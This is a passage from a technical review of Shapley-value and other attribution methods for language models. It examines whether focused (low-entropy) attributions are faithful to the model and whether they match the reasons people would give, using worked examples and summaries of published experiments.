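Probability cannot exceed 1, so the word added second has less room to raise it. This makes strong words partly redundant and evens out their shares. If two words added 40 and 10 to the log-odds, either alone would bring the probability close to 1, and their shares would be nearly 50% each. With log-odds as the payoff, the shares would be 80% and 20%. A more confident model can therefore look less focused when the payoff is probability, even if the words have the same relative weights.

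Monteiro Paes and colleagues use log probabilities partly because they tend to be closer to additive than probabilities are. That holds when the answer is unlikely for every coalition, because log probability and log-odds then change by almost the same amount. But in the table the answer starts at 50%, and log probability is the furthest of the three payoffs from the 80/20 split.

Using answer similarity as the payoff can change concentration more abruptly. In the simplest version, the payoff is 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives that answer whenever its log-odds are above zero, the same two words have very different shares depending on the starting log-odds.

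| Starting log-odds | What keeps the answer the same | Shares with log-odds as payoff | Shares with same answer as payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Either word | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| −2 | The first word | 80%, 20% | 100%, 0% |
| −4.5 | Both words together | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

Real similarity scores have intermediate values, which should soften these jumps without removing them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attributions from five text-only payoffs with those from log probabilities. In two of their comparisons, the first using a linear approximation and the second a local version of Shapley values, the rank correlations were only 0.43 to 0.58. The text-only payoffs agreed better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95. In the second comparison, which used questions about Wikipedia passages, the rank correlations with log probabilities were 0.44 to 0.47, but the cosine similarities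 were 0.77 to 0.81. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so the payoffs probably disagreed more about the small ones, which can substantially affect entropy.

In the survey, participants preferred explanations based on one text-only payoff to those based on log probabilities, by 64% to 31%. But they rated the concentration of both near the middle of a seven-point scale (4.7 and 4.3), with no significant difference. A visible difference in focus therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference.

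### Random answers

When a model samples its tokens, efficiency can fail unless the experimenter stores and reuses the model's output for each coalition. Naudot and colleagues also examine symmetry and the null-player property for four methods.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
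| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Here, "Yes" means that a unit is guaranteed a score of zero if including it never changes the observed payoff. When the model's answers are random, the observed payoff nearly always changes, even for a word that has no effect on the probability of any answer. Such words therefore get non-zero scores even when the experimenter evaluates every coalition.

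For example, suppose one of ten units raises the similarity score by 0.4, the others have no effect on it, and each coalition's stored payoff varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Shapley formula averages out much of this variation, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.02 in each unit's score. The top-1 share still falls from 100% to about 72%, and the effective number rises from 1 to about 3. Storing answers doesn't reduce this effect.

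Naudot and colleagues compared the methods by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease given four to ten symptoms. Their reference was the Shapley values computed with new answers each time. The version with stored answers agreed with this reference most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. The reference was itself random, which may explain some of the disagreement.

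### Which tokens can receive credit

Researchers face a further choice with an ordinary chatbot, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score being explained, what is held fixed, the target output, the process that generates it, and which features can receive credit.

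Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only prompt tokens can receive credit, it goes mainly to "black". Both attributions can be correct, but they measure different things. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading the first as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

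Nguyen attributed a language model's short answers to 120 questions across all earlier tokens. The model's own previous tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention inside the model but carries no content. An attribution could therefore look focused because one formatting token has a large share.

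Making the generated tokens ineligible also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the score had a similar effect. Rankings based on a token's logit (its raw score), log probability and probability had correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. These results come from Integrated Gradients on one model, so the figures for Shapley values could differ.

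The same choice exists for Shapley values, where holding a unit fixed means keeping it in every coalition. If "good" is fixed in "not very good", the remaining scores are −4.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "very", so "not" has a share of 90%. Scoring all three words and then dropping "good" gives "not" a share of 94%. Researchers who exclude template text or earlier output therefore need to report whether they did so before or after computing the scores.

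## Does a focused attribution identify what the model relied on?

Even when a researcher computes exact Shapley values and reports every set-up choice, low entropy shows only that a few units hold most of the credit. To learn whether the model relied on those units, the researcher has to change them and observe the output. Evaluation papers usually measure concentration and reliance separately. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), for example, lists faithfulness and complexity as different properties, although it also calls a high Gini coefficient "more desirable".

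### How researchers test faithfulness

Most tests keep or remove the highest-scoring units and record the probability of the model's original answer. Here $p(S)$ is that probability when only coalition $S$ remains, and $R$ is the set of top-scoring units. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing $R$, $p(N)-p(N\setminus R)$, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything except $R$, $p(N)-p(R)$, and should be small.

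For "not very good", the original answer is "negative", with a probability of 88%.

| Word | Probability of "negative" without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of "negative" with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5% | 83 points | 73% | 15 points |
| good | 73% | 15 points | 12% | 76 points |
| very | 88% | 0 points | 50% | 38 points |

"Not" ranks first on both tests, but the second-ranked word differs between them. Removing "good" affects the prediction more than removing "very", but "good" on its own supports the opposite prediction.

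Deletion and insertion curves repeat these tests for every number of units. A deletion curve plots the probability as the experimenter removes units from the highest score to the lowest, and an insertion curve plots it as they add units to an empty input in the same order. Ranking the example's words by absolute score gives a deletion curve of 88%, 5%, 50% and 50%, and an insertion curve of 50%, 73%, 88% and 88%. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

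As Myana and colleagues point out, these curves depend only on the order of the scores. Cubing every score in the example keeps the order but raises the share of "not" from 77% to 99% and lowers the effective number of units from 1.9 to 1.1. Both curves stay the same. A deletion or insertion test therefore can't confirm that an attribution has the right degree of concentration.

In another kind of test, the experimenter adds a word that gives away the label to the training texts, trains a model on them and checks whether the attribution picks out that word. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) did this with Yelp reviews and computed SHAP values for 100 test reviews. In BERT, the added words had larger average values than the other words, positive for one rating and negative for another.

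An experimenter who plants a cue knows only part of what the model relies on, because a model may learn the cue and still use other words. A one-word cue also favours focused attributions. The same study used other shortcuts, including a text's register and its author, which show up in many words. If a model relied on register, a faithful attribution would have to be spread across many words.

### Cases in which concentration and faithfulness come apart

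A method that always gives all the credit to the first token has an entropy of 0 for every text, but its attributions explain nothing because it never uses the model. Exact Shapley values can't do this, because a token that never affects the payoff scores zero, but some other methods come close. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used gradients to explain how Llama 3.1 8B classified short phrases from film reviews. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method selected the word "a" and none of the adjectives. In this and three similar phrases, the selected tokens preserved the model's classification no better than any of the random selections they were compared with.

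Exact Shapley values can also be perfectly focused and leave out a word that matters. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "good" alone a log-odds of 3 and "pretty" alone 1, but gives "pretty good" only 2 because "pretty" weakens "good". "Good" adds 3 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2. "Pretty" adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins second, so its value is 0. The entropy is 0 and "good" gets all the credit, although deleting "pretty" would raise the log-odds from 2 to 3.

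Diffuse attributions can come from very simple rules. If a prompt states a fact five times and the model takes a majority vote among the mentions, each mention gets a fifth of the credit by symmetry. Several other rules would produce the same split.

| Rule for five words | Shapley value of each | Effective number of units | Fewest words that preserve the payoff | Fewest removals that bring it to 0 |
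|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A majority is enough | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All five are necessary | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Each adds 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The attributions are identical under both rules, but a one-word explanation would be enough to reproduce the answer under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule would require at least five words.

### Theoretical limits

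*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero, SHAP gives every input the same score, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

They blame the additivity property, which they regard as mathematically convenient but hard to justify for models that aren't additive. Equal shares are reasonable if the question is which inputs are necessary, since setting any one input to zero makes the product zero. But a person asking which input was unusual would want a different answer.

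Kumar and colleagues also discuss a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People explaining the wings prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The Shapley values for a beetle with both mutations match this preference, with 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. If the beetle has only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each. Adding a redundant second mutation therefore raises the top-1 share from 50% to 67%, even though the rule is the same and temperature is necessary in both cases.

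Two other papers call a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, but would not if any feature were dropped from the set. In "not very good", keeping "not" guarantees a negative verdict whichever other words remain, so "not" is the only relevant word. "Good" is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 0.67. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

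These results are less damaging than the titles suggest. "Good" does change the payoff, but never enough to change the answer once "not" is present, so giving it a score above zero is defensible. *A Refutation* also leaves to future research how common the problematic functions are. But the results do show that a Shapley ranking can't be read as a list of the words that guarantee the answer.

#### The impossibility theorem

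In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution can reveal how a model's output responds to small changes in a feature. They consider any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is a version of the efficiency property that requires the feature scores to sum to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Linearity requires that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

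The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, any test for local behaviour that uses only the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

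Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that none does. If a test based on the attribution detects at least 80% of real dependences, then for some model it must also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing without the attribution.

For a model with one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the model's output at the actual input minus its average output over the baseline. Adjusting the output elsewhere can make this difference any number, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the input.

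Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether this worst-case result holds for trained models, which may be better behaved. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 examples per network. They then varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the attributions predicted whether increasing it raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

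Another objection matters more for text. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word has only two if an experimenter either keeps or removes it. Shapley values also average over the effects of removing words, but not over the effects of small changes to a number.

A similar problem still arises for words. With three or more units, for any list of Shapley values and any list of leave-one-out scores, some payoff table has both. If the empty payoff is 0, the Shapley values fix the total payoff, because they add up to it, and the leave-one-out scores then fix the payoffs of coalitions missing one unit. The payoffs of single units remain free, and changing them can redistribute the Shapley values in any way that keeps the total the same. Take this table for units A, B and C:

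| Coalition | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so the entropy is 0. But removing A from the full input leaves the payoff at 1, while removing either B or C lowers it to 0. The attribution is exact and perfectly focused, yet it gives all the credit to the only unit whose removal from the full input has no effect. A real language model would rarely behave this oddly, but only measuring its payoffs can show that it doesn't.

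Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when features are continuous. In their example with ten pixels, detecting at least 90% of dependences without false alarms takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Text can require very few. One extra model call shows whether the answer would change without a certain word, though only for the method used to remove it.

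#### Interaction indices

An explanation can distinguish a rule that needs any one word from a rule that needs all of them by including scores for combinations of units. The Shapley interaction index measures how much more two units add together than separately, averaged over coalitions of the others. For the five-word rules, each pair scores 1/4 if all the words are necessary and −1/4 if any one is enough. But the index doesn't distinguish a majority vote from a rule in which each word adds 0.2. Each pair scores 0 in both cases; in the majority vote, positive and negative interactions cancel.

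*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) uses Harsanyi dividends. A dividend is the amount that belongs to one exact combination of units, like the −3 for "not" and "good" in the first worked example. A positive dividend for a pair indicates that the units are complements, and a negative one indicates that they are substitutes. The full list of dividends determines the payoff table, so it distinguishes all four rules, but it has 31 entries for five words and over a million for 20.

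Measuring only pairwise interactions may lose too much. Delbianco and Tohmé computed all the dividends for a model with 15 features that forecasts retail orders, and found large interactions among as many as five features. An approximation limited to pairs explained about 90% of the variation in payoffs, but its error on an alternative division of credit was about 0.18 of the total. Adding a few three-way terms reduced that error to 0.02.

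They also report how far credit could move between features before some group received less than it earns alone. If two words are both necessary for a payoff of 1, either could get anything from 0 to 1. If each adds 1/2, each must get exactly 1/2. If either word is enough, each earns 1 alone, so no division of the single payoff of 1 can give both what they earn alone. The ranges therefore distinguish three rules that have identical Shapley values.

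Entropy is still a poor measure of simplicity when it is computed from interaction scores. Sun applies the same entropy formula to explanations made of linked tokens or spans. Applied to a full list of dividends, the formula would give the "all" rule an effective number of 1, since only the five-word combination has a nonzero dividend. The "any" rule would score 31, because every combination has a dividend of 1 or −1. The "any" rule would therefore look far more complicated, even though a single word can satisfy it.

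### Experiments with language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long ones (IMDB), pairs of sentences to compare (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They explained the models with attention weights and gradients, not with SHAP. For up to 500 texts per dataset, they kept the top 20% of tokens and calculated how much of the prediction survived,

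$$\frac{s(R)-s(\emptyset)}{s(N)-s(\emptyset)},$$

where $s$ is the prediction score. For "not" in "not very good", using probabilities, this is 0.61.

They then kept 50 random selections of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these selections that the attribution beats, so chance is about 50% (slightly less, because ties count as losses). The comparison matters because removing 80% of a text produces a strange input whichever tokens remain, and a raw score reflects both that effect and the quality of the attribution.

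They also compared two removal methods, deleting the other tokens and replacing them with passages from other texts. The choice sometimes reversed the verdict.

| Model, dataset and attribution method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
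| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The 44-point gap in the first row is the largest. For attention on the three datasets of shorter texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on those datasets, but replacement did for most models on the long IMDB reviews.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these attributions "anti-faithful". That seems too strong for half of them, which were within five points of chance. Others were clearly worse. For example, gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI had a win rate of 29.5%. In a separate test of prompt wording, the win rate for that combination ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. GPT-2's accuracy was only 31% to 34% on this three-way task, so the attributions mostly explained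 guesses.

Which method looks better can also depend on how many tokens are kept. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention 54.5% to 47.2% when the experimenters kept a tenth of the tokens, but lost 42.0% to 66.6% when they kept half.

Agreement with human explanations can't replace these tests either. On e-SNLI, the correlation between win rate and overlap with the words people had marked was between −0.02 and 0.04 for each of three models. Basu and Chakraborty didn't measure concentration, and keeping a fixed 20% of tokens removes most of concentration's influence. Their results therefore don't show whether focused attributions have higher win rates, but they do show that one test with one removal method would be a poor way to find out.

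### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some faithfulness tests depend on concentration by construction. Soft tests were designed to use the whole attribution instead of only the ranking. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1, then keep each token with a probability equal to its score. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 therefore keeps the entire text, so the output doesn't change and the soft sufficiency score is perfect (higher is better in this version). But this attribution has maximum entropy and doesn't show which tokens matter.

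*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports an example of this bias. Across explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's classifications of IMDb reviews, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores came second on soft sufficiency, at 0.132, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138. The other methods kept 8 to 21 words and scored 0.032 to 0.089. A study using this test could easily conclude that diffuse attributions are more faithful, when they scored higher only because they left more of the review in place.

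Their correction raises all of an attribution's scores to the same power, chosen to make the average equal a target $\pi$, so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of the text. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results. Over five datasets, random scores fell to last place on sufficiency, with 0.427 on Llama against 0.459 to 0.505 for the other methods. Random scores also came last on Mistral 7B.

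The corrected comprehensiveness test was less convincing, because on Llama random scores still beat three of the eight real methods, including attention. Huang and Chan also checked whether the corrected tests simply favour evenly spread scores. They concluded that the tests don't, since random scores were the most evenly spread and generally did poorly.

### Concentration and faithfulness across methods

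The image study by Myana and colleagues compares concentration with other properties more directly. They applied six attribution methods, including their own, ERIG, to six image models. They measured concentration in five ways, including entropy, the Gini coefficient and how well the attribution map compresses as an image file. They also estimated the noise in each map from irregular variation between neighbouring pixels.

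None of the five measures ranked the 36 combinations of model and method in the same order as the noise estimates. The highest rank correlation was 0.66, or 0.43 when ERIG was excluded. This is partly because entropy and the Gini coefficient ignore position, so scrambling a map's pixels turns it into visual noise without changing either score.

The IDGI method produced the most concentrated attributions on five of the six models by the Gini coefficient, and was second only to ERIG by entropy. It also had the poorest overlap with the outlines of the objects in the photographs, which Myana and colleagues attribute to a few isolated pixels with extremely large values. But a model may rely on the background, so overlap with an object does not measure faithfulness. On the deletion test, IDGI ranked first or second on every model.

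Their published scores contain some evidence in favour of concentration. On all six models, the two methods with the lowest entropy, ERIG and IDGI, also had the two best deletion scores. But Guided Integrated Gradients, which was always among the three most concentrated methods by the Gini coefficient, had the worst deletion score on five models and the second worst on the other. ERIG and IDGI both weight pixels by squared gradients, which could explain their low entropy and their good deletion scores without either causing the other, but six methods are too few to tell.

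People's success with short explanations is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), another study of image models, found that the least complex method was the most useful to people on one of its three datasets. Across all three, the relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

### When a short faithful explanation exists

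Sometimes a few units really are enough. If a model gives the same answer with almost the same probability when it sees only three words of a prompt, naming those words is a short explanation that passes a strict test of sufficiency. Concentrated Shapley values predict this whenever the payoff is additive, because then

$$v(S)-v(\emptyset)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

for every coalition $S$. If all the scores are also positive, the top-$k$ share is exactly the fraction of the payoff difference that survives when only the top $k$ units remain. Three words with 95% of the credit would preserve 95% of it.

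Interactions between units can make a set's actual payoff differ from the payoff its scores predict, but checking this takes only one model call per set. In "not very good", the score of "not" predicts a payoff of −2.83 for that word alone, but the actual payoff is −1. In "pretty good", "good" gets all the credit and has a predicted payoff of 2, but its actual payoff is 3. When the gap is large, the top-$k$ share does not measure sufficiency for that text.

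A convincing test would keep only the top few units and compare the result with random sets of the same size, using at least two removal methods. A second test would remove those units from the full text to check whether they are necessary. If the model gives the same answer in both tests, the units were sufficient but redundant, as under the "any" rule, and the model may have relied on other words that carry the same information.

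The evidence from such tests is mixed. Huang and Chan didn't test SHAP, but in their results for Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when they kept about half to two thirds of the text. The methods had no clear advantage at smaller fractions, where a focused attribution should do best. These results don't show whether the model needed more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The test also blanks out words inside the model, which may disrupt short sentences more than long ones.

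Longer inputs may be more promising. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) trains a method that uses a model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing text. Pruning the less important parts of the context with this method improved the model's answers in a question-answering task, which suggests that a smaller part of the context was enough for a good answer. But because the answers changed, the discarded text must have influenced the model in at least some cases.

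A diffuse attribution doesn't rule out a short explanation either, as the "any" rule shows, so it can be better to search for one directly. For a 20-word text, testing every set of up to three words takes 1,350 model calls, fewer than the SHAP library's default of 2,088 for a text of that length. For a 100-word text, it would take 166,750 calls, so a researcher would have to use an attribution or some other shortcut to choose which sets to test.

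## Do focused attributions match the reasons people would give?

Even when a few words are enough to reproduce a model's answer, a person might name different words as the reason for it. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, by the researchers who built SyntaxShap, makes the most explicit claim that low entropy suits human readers. The paper introduces a method called ConceptX and describes its lower-entropy explanations as "more focused and discriminative" than TokenSHAP's. It says they are well suited to human decision-making because they highlight only a few inputs.

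### Why ConceptX has lower entropy

ConceptX scores only content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, which it selects using ConceptNet, a database of links between concepts. It deletes some of these words, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and measures how close the model's new answer is to a target. The target can be the original answer, a reference text or an aspect such as "woman" or "harmful". ConceptX computes the scores with TokenSHAP's difference-of-averages rule, so they aren't Shapley values either.

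The table shows entropy averaged over three language models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini). The datasets are general instructions (Alpaca), film reviews (SST-2), harmful requests (SALAD-Bench) and prompts designed to bring out gender stereotypes (GenderBias).

| Dataset | ConceptX, all versions | TokenSHAP | Random scores on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.39–1.40 | 2.39 | 2.47 |
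| SST-2 | 1.11–1.16 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| SALAD-Bench | 1.05–1.08 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| GenderBias | 1.60–1.64 | 3.03 | 3.07 |

ConceptX's entropy is about half of TokenSHAP's or less, but ConceptX also scores fewer units. The comparison has no baseline that gives random scores to only the content words.

A rough calculation can fill the gap. If $n$ units get random scores $u_i$ between 0 and 1, the scores add up to about $n/2$, and $-\sum u_i \ln u_i$ is about $n/4$. The average entropy is then approximately

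$$\ln\frac{n}{2}+\frac{n/4}{n/2}=\ln n-0.19\ \text{nats}=\log_2 n-0.28\ \text{bits}.$$

The exact averages are slightly higher when there are few units: 0.81 bits for two, 1.35 for three, 1.75 for four and 2.07 for five.

The published entropies only make sense in bits. The random baseline is 3.07, but example prompts from GenderBias have 8 to 13 words, and the entropy of 13 words can't exceed 2.6 nats. In bits, random scores on about ten units would give 3.07, which fits the prompt lengths. ConceptX's entropies of 1.60 to 1.64 are what random scores on three or four units would give, and the example prompt "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has four content words.

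Amara and colleagues list the words that ConceptX kept in ten SST-2 sentences, 35 in total and between one and five per sentence. Random scores on those words would have an average entropy of about 1.47 bits. ConceptX's entropy is lower, so its scores may be somewhat more uneven than random ones. But if these sentences are typical, having fewer units accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop from 2.20 bits.

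One of the ten sentences is "the part where nothing 's happening". ConceptX keeps only the word "happening", so the entropy is 0 whatever the model does. When Amara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which word was most responsible for the negative sentiment, it chose "nothing". In another sentence it chose "utterly". ConceptX excludes both words beforehand, so its attributions couldn't have matched either choice.

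### Whether the more focused method picks better words

Amara and colleagues also checked whether the top-scoring word carried a review's sentiment. They deleted the word and measured the change in the predicted probability of that sentiment. The predictions came from a separate classifier trained on tweets, so the test favors words that convey sentiment in general. That makes it closer to a test of plausibility, and it doesn't show what the explained model relied on.

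| How the word was chosen | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 3B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.128 | 0.348 |
| ConceptX with deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| ConceptX with neutral replacements | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.172 | 0.259 |
| By asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

TokenSHAP's entropy on these reviews is almost the same as that of random scores, but its nearly even scores can still rank an influential word first. On Gemma, deleting TokenSHAP's top word had two and a half times the effect of deleting a random word, and a larger effect than deleting ConceptX's top word. The two methods were close on Mistral, with ConceptX slightly ahead. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds more to words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX doesn't score.

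ConceptX did better than TokenSHAP at finding the word that made a request harmful. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 46.3% of the unmodified attack prompts. Deleting a random word lowered this to 38.3%, deleting TokenSHAP's top word to 31.2%, and deleting ConceptX's top word to 24.2%. Deleting the word GPT-4o mini chose had a similar effect (23.3%).

However, this is weak evidence that low entropy indicates an accurate attribution. The ConceptX version that targets the aspect "harmful" is almost as focused as the other versions, with an entropy of 1.08 bits, but its rate of unsafe answers was 31.5%, no better than TokenSHAP's. ConceptX also has an advantage because it chooses only among content words. Deleting "steroids" from "Are steroids safe for women to use?" makes the question harmless whether or not the attribution is accurate. Deleting random content words would have shown how much of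 the improvement this explains.

ConceptX's strongest result is on GenderBias, where each prompt contains "You are a woman" or "You are a man". A stereotyped answer presumably depends on the word "woman" or "man". ConceptX ranked that word first or second in more than half of cases for all three models, while TokenSHAP did so in less than a tenth.

Part of this difference also comes from the number of units. A random ranking puts the gender word in the top two 50% of the time when there are four content words, but only 29% of the time when there are seven, as in "You are a man. Give advice on using public transport safely". ConceptX probably beats chance on the longer prompts, but by much less than the comparison with TokenSHAP suggests, because TokenSHAP did worse than the 20% expected by chance with ten units.

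Comparing versions of ConceptX is fairer because they score the same words. When the target was the aspect "woman" or "man" instead of the original answer, the gender word ranked first nearly twice as often, but entropy hardly changed (1.63 bits compared with 1.61). The explanations therefore matched the expected reason much better without becoming more focused.

### Agreement with words that people marked

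In some datasets, annotators have marked the words that justify each label, which allows a more direct test. These human reasons aren't always short. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an average of 3 marked words for SST-2 and 9 for HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. For CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the average is 15. (A language model marked the words for SST-2 and CoLA, and two people checked a sample.)

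An attribution split equally among exactly the words annotators marked would have an entropy of about 1.6 bits for SST-2, 3.2 for HateXplain and 3.9 for CoLA, so on CoLA a perfect match with the marked reasons would look diffuse. Annotators also disagree with each other. Their agreement was 0.84 for SST-2 but only 0.46 for HateXplain, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, showed how much the length of an explanation matters. They compared words that people marked with words selected by attention and gradient methods, but not SHAP. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. One of their datasets was e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences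 are related.

When a gradient method selected 20% of the words in each e-SNLI text, its selections for Llama 2 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100 against those of human annotators. The score rose to 37 when the method kept the same word ranking but selected as many words as the annotators had marked in each text. Random selections of the same size scored 27. An attribution can therefore agree better with people just because it highlights the right number of words.

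Fine-tuning also affected agreement. Before it, the open models were close to chance on e-SNLI, with about 33% accuracy on three labels. Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy and raised the gradient method's F1 score for Llama 2 from 37 to 46. But even before fine-tuning, Llama 2 could name words that matched the human ones with a score of 51 if the prompt gave it the correct label and the number of words. So a model can give human-like reasons for an answer that it mostly fails to find by itself.

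Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) tested SHAP on HateXplain in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each attribution's ranking separated the words people had marked from the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of words that were marked. SHAP scored 0.43 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa, a similar but better-trained model. Integrated Gradients scored 0.52 and 0.56, so the attribution method made more difference than the choice between these models.

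Training a version of RoBERTa to predict the marked words and to hide which demographic group a post was about raised SHAP's score to 0.52. Agreement had varied with the group a post targeted, from 0.37 to 0.45 for BERT, and the new model narrowed the gap between groups.

Their other measure handles focused attributions badly. It sets negative scores to zero and then highlights every token whose score is at least the median. If more than half of the tokens have a score of zero, the median is zero and the rule highlights the entire post. This would happen even if a single offensive word had the only positive score.

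In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) compared four attribution methods on sentiment, hate speech and fake news. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference words, up to 20 per text, and its rankings agreed with those of two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, recovered 47% to 59% of the reference words, the lowest share of the four methods for every model and label. Joshi and colleagues' own method recovered 64% to 76%.

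Joshi and colleagues describe SHAP's lists as shorter and more concentrated, and count this in its favour because the listed words are reasonably precise. That precision varies in their examples. For a complaint about a noisy phone, SHAP listed 12 words for each of two models. Seven matched the reference for Llama 3.2, including "trash" in first place, but only five matched for Qwen3, and "trash" was missing. Joshi and colleagues' own method listed 19 words for each model, of which 8 matched for Llama and 10 for Qwen. SHAP's list was therefore more precise than theirs for Llama but less precise for Qwen.

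Agreement with the reference also didn't predict the results of their faithfulness test, which didn't include SHAP. On HateXplain, their method recovered more reference words than Integrated Gradients for all three models. But masking its top words lowered accuracy less than masking Integrated Gradients' top words for Llama (45.5% versus 50.7%) and Qwen (44.3% versus 57.0%). Basu and Chakraborty similarly found almost no correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human-marked words.

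### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation could highlight words that nobody would have marked and still help people understand the model. One test is whether it helps an observer predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the usual design for human studies, in which participants predict the output first without explanations and then with them. Because such studies are slow and expensive, recent work often uses another language model as the observer.

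Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, received a passage, a model's answer to one question, and an explanation of that answer. It then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The attributions came from MExGen's version of SHAP. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

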